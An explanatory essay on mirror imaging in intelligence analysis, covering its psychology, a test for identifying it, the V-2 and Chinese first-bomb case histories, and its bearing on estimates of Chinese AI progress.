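# Mirror Imaging in Assessing a Rival's Path to Advanced Technology

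## What is mirror imaging, and what does it mean for technology?

Mirror imaging is the assumption, made without separate evidence, that a rival will act as one's own side did or would. The term is used in intelligence work, where analysts judge the plans of governments that hide them. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of papers he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, Heuer (1999) describes it as filling gaps in knowledge by assuming that the other side will do what the United States would do under similar circumstances. He counts reasoning that begins "if I were running the Indian Government" as an example. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the American agencies' failure to foresee India's 1998 nuclear tests, spoke of an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

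Mirror imaging does the most harm when it enters an intelligence estimate, a formal judgment by intelligence agencies about something they cannot observe directly, such as the date of a rival's first weapon. The best-known kind in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate, which the agencies prepare jointly for the president and other senior officials. Military planners use these estimates to decide what to build, and diplomats use them to decide what to ask for in a negotiation.

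Some estimates leave little room for assumption. Heuer gives the example of judging whether a military division is ready for combat. Analysts broadly agree on the procedure, so a wrong answer usually means wrong data. Other questions have many unknowns and no agreed method, and Heuer argues that the answers to these depend at least as much on the analyst's picture of how the other country works as on the reports coming in. Forecasting a rival's technology ten years out is mostly a question of this second kind. Analysts have to supply a picture of how the rival's programme will develop, and the history they know best is that of their own country's programme.

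In its general form, mirror imaging concerns what a rival wants and decides. *Mirror Imaging*, a post on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk, takes its main example from the Cold War. By the time of SALT II, the arms treaty that the United States signed in 1979 but never ratified, Soviet missiles could lift much heavier payloads than American ones. American doves assumed that Soviet leaders understood what a nuclear war would mean and were deterring one as best they could. Paul Nitze, who campaigned against the treaty, concluded from the missiles that Moscow meant to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. The post points out that Nitze wanted the same capability for the United States. It argues that both camps were mirror imaging, because doves saw what they hoped for and hawks saw what they feared and wished to copy.

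The example is ambiguous, because Nitze may have formed his view of Soviet doctrine first, from Soviet writings and missiles, and then recommended that Washington match it. His preferences would resemble his account of Soviet doctrine either way, so a resemblance like this proves little without evidence of how the analyst arrived at the account.

### Route, effort and aim

The narrower, technological form of mirror imaging concerns how a rival will reach a technology. It involves three assumptions that an analyst can make separately or together.

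One mirror-imaging assumption is that the rival will take the same technical route. A bomb can use plutonium, which is made in nuclear reactors, or enriched uranium, which is made in enrichment plants. An analyst whose own country used plutonium may watch a rival for reactors and overlook an enrichment plant. People sent to look in the wrong place may then honestly report that they found nothing.

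Another mirror-imaging assumption is that the rival will need as many years, as much money and as large an industry as one's own country did. The usual illustration is the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, cites the test as a surprise of timing because it came years before American intelligence expected it. The early date shows that the estimators were wrong about timing, but not that they had projected American needs onto Soviet engineers. Still, the leader's schedule is a doubtful guide to how long a follower will take, because the follower knows the technology can be built and may have the leader's published or stolen results to work from.

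The remaining assumption is that the rival has the same aim. In 1977, according to Heuer, many American analysts dismissed evidence of a South African nuclear test site because they reasoned that Pretoria had no enemy against which a bomb would be useful. An analyst may understand the physics and the budget and still reach the wrong conclusion if he judges the value of a bomb by Washington's aims rather than Pretoria's.

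Any one of these assumptions can be wrong while the others hold. For example, a rival can follow the leader's route exactly with a fraction of the effort. The assumptions also interact. A government that wants a few weapons for prestige does not need the industry required for a long war, so a method that the leader rejected as too slow may suit it well.

### Telling mirror imaging apart from other errors

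It is tempting to apply the label to any surprise, and then it explains nothing. Two neighbouring errors need separating from it in particular.

Contempt is the belief that the rival isn't good enough. Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute the American shock at Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, to a seemingly "backward" country having reached orbit first. Contempt leads analysts only to underrate a rival, while mirror imaging can also lead them to overrate one. An analyst who respects the rival's engineers may still assume they will follow his own country's schedule, and so expect their weapon too late (if they have found a short cut) or too early (if they lack something his own side took for granted). Contempt and mirror imaging often mix. In 1950, some Americans could not believe that China would send badly equipped troops against the United States Army in Korea, partly out of disdain and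 partly because they would never have accepted such odds themselves.

Heuer concedes that when an analyst cannot find out how the other side thinks, mirror imaging may be the only method left, but he objects to putting much confidence in the result. This seems right, and it considerably narrows the cases where mirror imaging is a mistake. When there is nothing else to go on, an analyst can reasonably start by guessing that a rival will follow the path his own country took. The mistake is to treat that guess as a finding, or to keep it despite better evidence. If an analyst has good reports that a rival is copying his country's design, and forecasts the same design for that reason, he isn't mirror imaging, because his forecast rests on evidence about the rival.

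Not every false assumption about a rival comes from mirror imaging. In the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, analysts judged that Iraq had continued its weapons of mass destruction programmes, but American forces found no evidence of this after the invasion. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, the analysts drew on Saddam Hussein's record of using such weapons and of deceiving and obstructing inspectors. On that account, they assumed Iraq would keep behaving as it had before. Langan Riekhof and Lin also list other reasons governments are surprised, including deliberate deception by the rival, leaders too busy with current events, and agencies that don't share what they know.

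A test helps to keep these apart. A failed estimate counts as a case of mirror imaging if:

1. evidence for another possibility was available to the analysts at the time;
2. they discounted it because their own side had not done it that way;
3. the estimate would otherwise have differed.

Suppose country A made its first nuclear weapon from plutonium after giving up on uranium enrichment as too slow. A's analysts are watching country B for reactors when they receive a report that B is buying equipment suited to enrichment. If they reject the report because they think B's engineers could never make the equipment run, that is contempt. If they reject it because the same source misled them last year, they are making an ordinary judgement about a source, though it may be mistaken. If they reject it because A tried enrichment and they assume no serious programme would bother with it, that is mirror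 imaging. If no report had come, they would have lacked information. Mirror imaging explains the failure only if accepting the report would have changed something in their estimate, such as the date or the list of sites to watch. If B's bomb had been due in the same year by either method, the analysts would have had the right date despite expecting the wrong method.

Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, gives some support to two of these requirements in his foreword to Heuer's book. He asks veteran officers to recall forecasts that were logically valid, almost unanimous and completely wrong. He then asks how often the fault lay in a premise that was not based on evidence, how often information casting doubt on that premise was already available, and how often a different premise would have changed the forecast. The questions are rhetorical and draw on his 32 years at the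 agency, but he gives no count of such cases.

The hardest thing to establish is why the analysts discounted the evidence. Heuer observes that analysts may be unaware of their own assumptions about a foreign country, so these seldom appear in writing. He also reports a study by Abraham Ben-Zvi of five failures to foresee a surprise attack. Whenever specific reports of preparations contradicted a broad strategic belief, analysts kept the belief and did not re-examine it as contrary reports piled up. This is good evidence that analysts discount such reports, but it doesn't establish why, because a strategic belief can come from the rival's past conduct or from wishful thinking as easily as from the example of one's own side. Showing mirror imaging requires evidence from closer to the moment of judgment, such as a dissenting memorandum and the answer it received.

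This makes the test strict, so some real cases of mirror imaging will fail it for lack of documents. But a looser test would count nearly every surprise on record as mirror imaging, because in hindsight one can almost always find a neglected report and some resemblance between what the analysts expected and what their own country had done.

### The AI terms

The same three assumptions reappear in outside judgments of Chinese AI, in a vocabulary that needs some explaining.

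**Compute** is the computing power used to develop, train and run AI models. During training, a model acquires its abilities by processing very large amounts of data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. People measure compute in chips, money, or FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. The choice of measure matters because a figure for the final training run alone leaves out the compute a company uses for experiments and for serving customers.

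**Scaling** means improving models by using more compute and more data. Researchers have found that a model's errors fall in a fairly regular way as both grow, though each further gain takes more compute and data than the last. American companies at the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models at a given date, have relied heavily on scaling. An analyst who assumes that a Chinese company must also rely on scaling is assuming the same route. If the analyst also assumes that the company must use as much compute as the Americans did, he is assuming the same effort.

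**Algorithmic efficiency** is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It rises when developers find better model designs, better training methods or better ways of choosing data. Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

Mirror imaging can enter this formula through the efficiency term. Suppose a rival has a quarter of the leader's compute but gets twice as much out of each unit. Its effective compute is then half the leader's (¼ × 2 = ½). An analyst who can count the rival's chips but cannot see inside its laboratories may use his own side's efficiency in place of the rival's, and he will then estimate a quarter. His estimate is half the true figure even though his chip count is correct. If the rival's efficiency were lower than the leader's, the same assumption would make him overestimate its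 effective compute.

**Distillation** is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In a simple version, the developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer's model gains some of the stronger model's skill without the developer repeating all the work behind it. This makes it harder to estimate a follower's effort from that of the first developer to reach a given level, who had no stronger model to learn from and did work that a follower may be able to skip.

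An **open-weight model** is one whose trained parameters the developer has published, so that anyone can run it or build on it. With a closed model, outsiders can only send questions through the company's own service. An analyst can test an open-weight model directly instead of relying on the developer's claims, but can't determine from the parameters alone how much compute was used to train it.

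Mirror imaging can lead American analysts to assume that China shares the aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Several leading American companies say they are trying to build it. Evidence from China is needed to tell whether Chinese companies and officials want the same thing, and as urgently.

### Why the question matters now

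American policy relies on estimates of how far behind Chinese AI is. The usual measure is the lag, the number of months since the leader first had the capability the follower has now. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has changed which chips the rules cover several times. The restrictions cost American chipmakers business, and a large part of the argument for accepting that loss is that fewer chips will keep China further behind. The lag also affects how long American companies could hold back a model for safety work without losing their lead. Analysts can measure part of the lag by testing the models Chinese companies release. For unreleased models and next year's lag, they have to rely on assumptions about what a Chinese developer needs.

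Langan Riekhof and Lin describe the unveiling in 2025 of the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI as a strategic shock to American policymakers, because it overturned the belief that China could not produce advanced, globally competitive AI at scale. They group it with Sputnik, as a surprise in which the surprised party had expected the opposite. This grouping does not show which error was behind the surprise. Some of those taken aback may have thought Chinese engineers second-rate, which is contempt. Others may have rated the engineers highly but assumed they would need as many chips as an American company, which is mirror imaging. The two errors have different remedies. An official who concludes from DeepSeek only that Chinese engineers are better than he thought will again misjudge how far China lags if he still assumes they need as much compute as an American company and they can in fact manage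 with less.

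## Why do analysts expect a rival to do what their own side did?

Most people judge others partly by themselves. In 1931 Katz and Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating in exams also expected more cheating from other students. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) refers to more than a hundred later studies that found the same link between people's own characteristics and their estimates of how common those characteristics are. This tendency, the false-consensus effect, offers one explanation of mirror imaging. Another is that intelligence agencies take their experts, instruments and records largely from their own country.

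### The false-consensus experiments

*The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) gave the effect its name and reports four studies with students at Stanford University. In one study, 320 students each read a short story that ended in a choice. In one story, a driver received a speeding ticket that got the weather, the time and the place wrong, and could either pay a $20 fine or contest the charge in court. The students estimated what share of their peers would choose each option, then gave their own choice. Those who would have paid the fine estimated on average that 72 per cent of their peers would pay it, while those who would have gone to court estimated 52 per cent. The estimates differed in the same direction for all four stories, by an average of 17 percentage points.

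Because an imaginary choice has no consequences, the researchers also gave 80 students a real one. The students had volunteered for a study of "communication techniques", and the experimenter asked them to walk around the campus for 30 minutes wearing a sandwich board and note how passers-by reacted. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half of them and "Repent" for the other half. They would get their course credit even if they refused. Each student privately ticked yes or no, then estimated how many others would agree. Of the 80, 48 (60 per cent) agreed and 32 refused. Those who agreed had estimated 62 per cent, which was nearly right, while those who refused had estimated 33 per cent, which was far too low.

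Ross and colleagues claim that people who make a choice think it more common than other people do, not that they think most people would make it. A man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few people would join him, but he finds it less odd than the rest of us do. In the same way, an American analyst may know that his country built something by an unusual method and still rate a rival's use of that method as more likely than a French analyst would.

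The students also rated the personalities of people who had supposedly agreed or refused to wear the board. Students who had refused to wear it themselves drew stronger conclusions about the character of someone who agreed than about a fellow refuser, while students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. If analysts behave similarly, they will take a rival's departure from their own side's method as a sign of something peculiar in the rival, such as backwardness or aggressive intent, and be slower to look for circumstances that made the choice sensible.

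Ross and colleagues suggest several explanations without deciding between them. People mix with others like themselves, and they find it easier to recall or imagine the choice they would make. They may also want to feel that their choice was the normal one. People have to fill in details that a description of a situation leaves out. A student who was asked to wear a sandwich board around campus and pictured classmates jeering would refuse and expect others to refuse.

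This last explanation fits intelligence work best, because analysts of a secret programme have to fill in many missing details. The experiments in *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) give it some support, since they produced larger effects on questions that left more room for interpretation. One of the Stanford studies, in which 80 students answered questions about their habits, traits and expectations, also supports it. Forecasts about public affairs produced the widest gaps between the estimates of students who held a view and those who did not. Students who expected a woman on the Supreme Court within ten years thought that 63 per cent of students shared this view, while those who did not expect it put the figure at 35 per cent. Questions about everyday activities, such as playing tennis or watching television, produced no significant gaps.

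### When projecting is sound

The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 to calling this consensus false. As Krueger and Clement explain his argument, a person's own choice is evidence about what people choose, and someone who knows little else should use it. Someone who refused and someone who agreed have different evidence, so they should reach different estimates. At least one estimate will be wrong, even if both people reasoned well.

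Dawes worked with a formula that goes back to the mathematician Laplace, usually called the rule of succession. If *n* cases are known and *k* of them went a certain way, the chance that the next one goes that way is:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose states can build a weapon by route A or route B, and an analyst has no idea how they choose. He treats every possible share of states choosing A, from none to all, as equally likely. If *k* of the *n* states he has observed chose A, the chance that the next state chooses A is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no cases, that chance is 1/2. After his own state chooses A, *k* and *n* are both 1, and the chance rises to 2/3.

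Seeing one state choose A makes it more likely that A is the popular choice. Suppose an unknown share *p* of states choose A, and all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The chance that one state chooses A is the average of *p*, which is 1/2. The chance that two states both choose A is the average of *p*², which is 1/3. So if the first state chose A, the chance that the second does too is 1/3 ÷ 1/2 = 2/3.

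Under the rule, a student who agreed to wear the sandwich board should expect 67 per cent of peers to agree, and a student who refused should expect 33 per cent to agree. The students' actual estimates were 62 and 33 per cent, about as good as they could have made if they knew nothing about their peers.

The rule therefore gives the analyst good grounds to think A the likelier route for a rival, but B still has one chance in three, so he has no grounds to stop looking for it. Rounding 2/3 up to near-certainty would make him too slow to change his mind when evidence for B arrives. Suppose he receives a report that is four times as likely to appear if the rival is using B as if it is using A. An analyst who began by giving B one chance in three moves from odds on B of 1 to 2 to odds of 4 to 2, and now thinks B the likelier route. An analyst who began 99 per cent sure of A moves from odds on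 B of 1 to 99 to odds of 4 to 99, so he still gives B only about 4 per cent. He has weighed the report correctly but will dismiss it, because he began with more confidence in A than one case could justify.

The formula also treats the two states as interchangeable, like two chips from the same urn. Real states differ in ways that affect the choice. One may be at war, with cheap electricity and plenty of engineers, while the other is in no hurry and cannot buy the equipment. The 2/3 figure assumes no prior knowledge, so it no longer applies when an analyst knows of such a difference.

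The figure also varies by technology. Suppose the analyst thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that physics makes only one of two routes, A or B, practical, though he can't say in advance which. If both are practical, he thinks each state chooses as if by tossing a coin. Once his own state has succeeded with A, the chance that the rival uses A is 0.8 + (0.2 × ½), or 90 per cent. If he were sure that states tossed coins, he would learn nothing about the rival from his own state's choice, and the figure would stay at 50 per cent. How far he should project his own side's choice onto the rival depends on why his side made it, which he can't learn from the choice alone.

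### What people do with better information

Dawes showed that projecting can be reasonable. Krueger and Clement tested whether people project for his reasons by giving students more information. If a person's own choice counts as just one case, other cases should soon outweigh it.

In one experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sign. They then imagined meeting one participant, then three, then 20, all of whom had agreed. By Laplace's rule, 20 out of 20 should have raised their estimates to about 95 per cent. Students who would have agreed themselves reached only 67 per cent, and those who would have refused reached 52. The gap between the two groups was 20 points at the start and still 15 at the end, when one more case, such as a student's own choice, should have moved an estimate by less than five points. Another 97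 students did the same exercise with coloured chips from an urn. After one blue chip, three-quarters of them left their estimate at 50 per cent instead of raising it to 67. Most students therefore ignored a single chip, but those in the first exercise still gave weight to their own preference after imagining 20 people who had all agreed.

In another experiment, Krueger and Clement asked 122 students at Brown University whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and what share of people would agree. Some students were informed in a narrow sense, by an explanation of the bias beforehand, the true percentage after each estimate, or both. With no help, students who agreed with a statement gave estimates about 13 points higher than students who disagreed. With both kinds of help, the difference was about 9 points, but the reduction was too small to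 tell apart from chance.

Even so, projecting made these students' estimates more accurate. When the researchers statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers, the estimates lost almost all of what little accuracy they had, which supports Dawes. But students with untypical answers projected just as much as those with typical ones. They had no sense of how good a guide their own answers were. A country's analysts may be in the same position if its own programme was untypical, as a first programme built in wartime might well be.

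The subjects in these experiments were undergraduates with a few minutes' instruction at most, so the results don't show whether professional analysts would reason the same way. Expertise could help, because an expert has more cases to compare, but it could also hurt, because the case he knows in most detail is usually his own side's. Heuer says in his preface that he chose the psychological findings that seemed most relevant to intelligence work and interpreted what they meant for analysts. The experiments did not test that link to intelligence work, which is his judgement.

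False consensus alone doesn't easily explain mirror imaging. In earlier work that Krueger and Clement report, people projected too much onto the general population and onto their own sex, but not onto groups they didn't belong to, and a rival state is clearly such a group. Perhaps engineers who study foreign missiles project onto the designers because they see them as fellow engineers with the same problem to solve. If that guess is wrong, the habit must come largely from how agencies work.

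### How the home programme gets into an estimate

The evidence on this question consists of recollections and case histories, mostly from officers who served in British intelligence during the Second World War or in American intelligence during the Cold War. They tend to write about cases that went wrong, so their accounts can show how their own side's programme influences an estimate but not how often it does harm. They also disagree with one another. Clark, in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence Analysis*, a CIA article from about 1974, described a field full of obstinate experts and eager contractors. His colleague Brown replied in *Another View of S&T Analysis* that this "just isn't the S&T intelligence that I know".

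An agency that wants to know whether a foreign weapon would work asks people who have built something similar, and most of those it can trust with secrets have worked for its own country. Some of what these experts know is true everywhere. *The Scientific Intelligencer* compares them to agents who spy on nature, which is the same on both sides of a border. They can tell the agency something about the rival by showing that a suspected weapon would break a law of physics. But experts who say that nobody would build a weapon that way may only be describing how their own laboratory worked.

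The physicist R. V. Jones, who joined British air intelligence in 1939, recalls in his 1947 lecture *Scientific Intelligence* that British experts were repeatedly wrong about new German weapons, even though they were usually better than the Germans in their own fields. He concluded that an agency should treat an expert as one more source and leave the final word to independent scientists who understand intelligence. His main example is a specialist whose opinion nearly stopped the flight that found Germany's radio beams for guiding bombers. But the specialist was wrong about how radio waves travel, so the story is better evidence for distrusting experts than for mirror imaging.

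In *Interaction in Weapons R&D*, a paper from a 1966 talk, Brandwein describes analysts' and consultants' reluctance to accept that another country had solved a problem differently, and traces it partly to pride. His examples are a Soviet radar whose frequency American analysts guessed from their own designs and a Soviet missile guidance system that differed from the American one.

Analysts have particular trouble assessing methods that their own side has abandoned. Clark thought the most dangerous situation was when a rival develops a weapon and one's own side does not. The sceptics are then often scientists who tried something similar, failed, and feel bound to discourage everyone else. Their failure is evidence that others may fail too, but a later programme may have better materials and a larger budget. The home side's specialists also move on to other work, and eventually few people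 remain who would recognise the method from a photograph. Clark expected analysts of chemical and biological weapons to meet this problem more often, because the United States had stopped its own weapons research in those fields.

Instruments can have the same bias. Engineers who design a detector for secret weapons work need to know what such work gives off, and the easiest programme to measure is their own. A plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel releases radioactive krypton gas, but a plant that enriches fresh uranium does not. A continent-wide network of krypton monitors could therefore miss an enrichment plant, and officials might take the lack of a signal as proof that there is no bomb programme. The case for this cause rests more on physics and inference than on testimony. Unlike the other causes, it can mislead even an unbiased analyst, because he never receives the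 evidence he would need.

Even a well-placed agency sees little of a new weapon in its early years. According to Brandwein, the Soviet Union could hide a long-range missile from the start of design until the first flight tests, a gap of three to five years. Planners wanted estimates in the meantime, so analysts had to assume how the work was going. Brandwein admits that American analysts usually credited Soviet scientists with solving problems without specific evidence that they had. He adds that estimates of Soviet progress tended to rise as Western scientists became surer of solving the same problem themselves. This is an unusually plain description of mirror imaging by an insider, though he gives no figures.

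Clark lists six sources for the technical analyst: photographs, intercepted signals, human sources, foreign publications, the results of American work, and the laws of physics. He includes American work because it shows what has been done. Analysts can reasonably use it to establish what is possible, but they are mirror imaging when they use it to decide what the rival is doing. Clark also mentions that some analysts found it easier to get information about Soviet research than about American research. If they were right, some estimates may have copied only a general impression of how Americans did things.

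Once analysts make such a forecast, they may never find evidence that disproves it. As an Air Force intelligence officer in the early 1960s, Clark read year after year that the Soviet Union was probably developing an advanced type of radar for its fighters and would deploy a computerised air defence system like the American SAGE. By 1974, as far as he could tell, it had done neither. No report could prove that the projects did not exist, so the forecasts were as hard to refute as they had been ten years earlier. Still, each year without a sign of either system should have made the forecasts seem slightly less likely.

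## When have analysts watched for the wrong technical route?

Some estimates can be tested more directly than Clark's forecasts of Soviet radar, because analysts obtain physical evidence of the rival's work. In 1944 a German test rocket came down in Sweden, in 1964 dust from a Chinese bomb drifted as far as Alaska, and in 1991 inspectors in Iraq photographed lorries carrying parts of a machine that few engineers had seen since the 1940s. These finds showed that specialists had expected the wrong method. Whether their own side's experience misled them is harder to establish, and the answer differs from case to case.

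### Germany's V-2 rocket

By the spring of 1943 British intelligence had several reports that Germany was developing a long-range rocket at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, and had secretly recorded two captured generals talking about one. Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, collected the evidence for the cabinet and took advice from British rocket makers, whose rockets burned cordite, the solid propellant used in guns, and flew a few miles at most. The advisers calculated that a rocket able to reach London from the Continent would weigh sixty tons or more, with a warhead of several tons.

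This figure followed from the design of solid-fuel rockets, which burn their propellant inside the casing, so the whole casing has to be strong enough to hold the pressure. A liquid-fuel rocket keeps fuel and oxygen in thin tanks and pumps them into a small engine, so only the engine has to withstand the full pressure. The saving in metal matters greatly because a rocket's final speed depends on how many times heavier it is at launch than when its propellant runs out.

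With the propellants of the 1940s, a single-stage rocket needed a ratio of about three to carry from northern France to London. Let *W* be the weight of the warhead, *P* the weight of the propellant, and *c* the weight of casing, tanks and engine for each ton of propellant. Then:

W + cP + P = 3 × (W + cP), so P = 2W / (1 − 2c)

Suppose the warhead weighs one ton and *c* is the ratio of metal to propellant by weight. If *c* is one third, the rocket needs 6 tons of propellant and weighs 9 tons at launch. If *c* is 0.45, it weighs 30 tons, and if *c* is 0.48, it weighs 75. At 0.5, no rocket of any size would work. These are round numbers for illustration, not the ones the British advisers used, but they show how a modest difference in the weight of the metal can make a practical weapon impractical. In the standard British rockets of the war, the metal weighed more than the cordite propellant,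 so *c* was above 1.

An engineer who assumed the German rocket burned cordite could therefore conclude that it was impossible or, if he thought the Germans had found a somewhat lighter casing, that it was gigantic. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, leaned towards the first view and suggested that the long objects in photographs of Peenemünde might be dummies. Others feared a huge rocket with a warhead of up to ten tons. The two sides quarrelled for months, but much of their quarrel rested on the same assumption about fuel.

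There was plenty of evidence that a rocket could run on liquid fuel instead. Robert Goddard had flown a small one in Massachusetts in 1926, and enthusiasts in Berlin had fired theirs openly in the early 1930s. In England, Isaac Lubbock, an engineer at Shell, had run a rocket engine on petrol and liquid oxygen. In the autumn of 1943 he argued that the Germans could have built a long-range rocket along those lines. Sir Alwyn Crow, who directed British rocket development and was the country's leading expert on cordite rockets, was not persuaded.

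Wreckage showed that the V-2 was a liquid-fuel rocket. A test rocket strayed into Sweden in June 1944, and the Swedes let the British have the remains. The Polish resistance recovered parts of another and got them to London that July. The debris included pumps, which a solid-fuel rocket does not need. By the end of August, R. V. Jones, the physicist in air intelligence, had put the launch weight at about 12 tons and the warhead at about one ton, and both estimates were close. The V-2 burned alcohol and liquid oxygen, and carried roughly 3 tons of structure for nearly 9 tons of propellant. The first ones hit London on 8 September.

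The rocket case is better evidence for mirror imaging than Jones's story of the radio beams, because Crow and his colleagues understood cordite correctly but wrongly assumed that the Germans used it. They knew about Lubbock's engine, and accepting that the rocket could use one like it would have cut their estimate of its weight by at least four fifths. They seem to have discounted the engine because they did not work with liquid fuel themselves.

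Two things weaken the case a little. The best-known account of the quarrel is a memoir published in the 1970s by Jones, who took part in it. Cherwell also had a separate argument, that a rocket was a wasteful way to deliver a ton of explosive when a small pilotless aircraft could do it more cheaply. He was right about the cost, and the pilotless aircraft, the V-1, did arrive first, but he was wrong to suppose that the expense would put the Germans off. The scepticism also did less harm than it might have, because the Royal Air Force bombed Peenemünde in August 1943 while the experts were still arguing.

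### China's first atomic bomb

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 at Lop Nur, in its western desert. American intelligence agencies had found the site beforehand and were half expecting a test, so the bomb's fuel surprised them more than its date.

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split readily enough to sustain an explosion, and there are two practical choices. One is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. Engineers make it by running a reactor on uranium, some of which turns into plutonium, and then dissolving the used fuel to extract it. The extraction is dangerous, but ordinary chemistry can separate plutonium from uranium because they are different elements.

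The other choice is U-235, a light form of uranium that makes up about 0.7 per cent of the metal as mined. Nearly all the rest is U-238, which will not sustain an explosion. The two are chemically almost identical, so enrichment plants separate them by their small difference in weight. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas against a porous barrier, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more often. The molecules weigh 349 and 352 units, so a single barrier can raise the ratio of U-235 to U-238 by a factor of at most √(352/349), or about 1.0043. Going from 0.7 to 90 per cent U-235 means multiplying that ratio by about 1,240. That takes more than 1,600 stages even if each one works perfectly, and real plants need several thousand, so a diffusion plant is enormous and uses a great deal of electricity.

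The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all used plutonium in their first tests. According to Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, a strong presumption that China would do the same goes back to a National Intelligence Estimate of December 1960. Analysts treated China's uranium mines and metal plants as signs of a plutonium programme, although they noted that the early stages of processing could also supply an enrichment plant. They guessed that a reactor might start in late 1961 and that a test would most probably follow in 1963.

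Expecting China to begin with plutonium was a reasonable starting point. By Laplace's rule, an analyst who knew only that all four earlier states had begun with plutonium should have given the fifth a 5/6 chance of doing the same and a 1/6 chance of beginning with uranium. But analysts also had aerial photographs from 1959 of a large building at Lanzhou, on the Yellow River, that looked like a Soviet diffusion plant. In the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962), the agencies judged that China would try to produce U-235 at some point, but had no evidence that it was doing so yet.

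Then in 1963 U-2 spy planes photographed a heavily guarded installation at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. In *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), the agencies identified it as a small air-cooled reactor for making plutonium. They knew of no Soviet reactor of that type, but noted that Britain and France had both made their first plutonium in such reactors and that the designs had been published. From then on, the agencies based their forecast of China's first test on the supposed reactor. It would need a year to irradiate its fuel, and the Chinese would need another 9 to 12 months to cool the fuel, extract the plutonium and make a device. If the reactor had started in early 1962, the first test could come in early 1964, and ordinary difficulties would delay it to late 1964 or 1965.

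The agencies examined Lanzhou in 1963 and calculated that producing weapons-grade uranium would take at least twice the floor area of its main building. The latest photographs showed only two of a probable 38 transformers in place. The agencies therefore thought Lanzhou could not produce weapons-grade uranium before 1966, and more likely not until 1968 or 1969. They considered any other method of enriching uranium in quantity extremely unlikely.

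In August 1964 satellite photographs of Lop Nur showed a 325-foot tower at the centre of a partly built ring, with bunkers and positions for instruments. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), written with help from the other agencies, concluded that this was a test site and could be ready in about two months. But new evidence suggested that the Baotou reactor had started only in late 1963 or early 1964, so the analysts expected no plutonium before the middle of 1965. They conceded that it was odd to prepare a site so far ahead of the bomb, but attributed this to the remoteness of Lop Nur, the shortage of Chinese scientists, and Beijing's habit of letting different parts of a programme advance unevenly. On balance they expected no test before the end of the year, though they could not rule one out.

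The analysts could have explained the tower more simply by supposing that China had another source of fuel. They considered this possibility and described in some detail a second, water-cooled reactor, perhaps hidden in Sichuan, that might have started in 1962 or 1963. They mentioned the Lanzhou enrichment plant mainly as an example of a Chinese project behind schedule. The old presumption about plutonium shows most clearly in the estimate where the analysts were willing to imagine an undiscovered reactor but not an enrichment plant that was further along than it looked.

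In September, however, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American colleague that China could test at almost any time. According to *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014), CIA analysts replied that American evidence pointed to a date after 1964, unless China had a reactor they had not found. On 29 September the State Department announced that a test might come soon. The day before the explosion, Chamberlain (1964) withdrew the August judgment in *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a memorandum from the CIA's scientific intelligence office, and said a test could occur at any time. He changed his mind because the site was ready and the Baotou reactor might have started earlier than he had thought. He still held that Lanzhou was only partly complete and could not supply a bomb.

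When the test came, President Johnson (1964), in *Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device*, said it did not surprise his government. That was fair about the date, at least by mid-October, but his government did not yet know what the bomb was made of.

An Air Force unit in Alaska collected good samples of debris from the Chinese test, and analysis showed that the bomb used highly enriched uranium. A bomb splits only part of its fuel and scatters the rest as fine dust, which the wind carries for thousands of miles. Aircraft collect the dust on filters, and laboratories sort its uranium atoms by weight. If the bomb used enriched uranium, the uranium in the dust has a far higher proportion of U-235 than natural uranium. Laboratories can check this against the fragments of the split atoms, since plutonium produces roughly ten times as much ruthenium-106 as U-235 does.

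According to *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang 2017), which draws on Chinese sources, China had planned to make plutonium first for much the same reason that American analysts expected it to, which was that an enrichment plant would cost too much and use too much electricity. But in 1956 its negotiators in Moscow asked for an enrichment plant anyway, because they wanted China to be able to make every kind of nuclear fuel at home, and the Soviet side agreed to supply used equipment. Construction at Lanzhou began in 1958. When Moscow withdrew its experts in August 1960, the enrichment plant was much further along than China's first plutonium reactor, so the ministry in charge suspended the reactor and put Lanzhou first.

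Chinese engineers finished installing the plant's machinery by November 1962 and started the first group of stages in April 1963, three months before the American agencies judged that the plant was years from producing weapons-grade uranium. The plant began producing uranium enriched to 90 per cent on 14 January 1964, and a workshop had made the core of the first bomb by the end of May. China's first plutonium reactor, at Jiuquan in the north-west, did not start until October 1966, two years after the bomb was tested. The Americans had based their timetable on an installation at Baotou, which according to Burr and Richelson was a plant for making nuclear fuel components. It is not one of the two reactors that Zhang lists as having made China's weapons plutonium.

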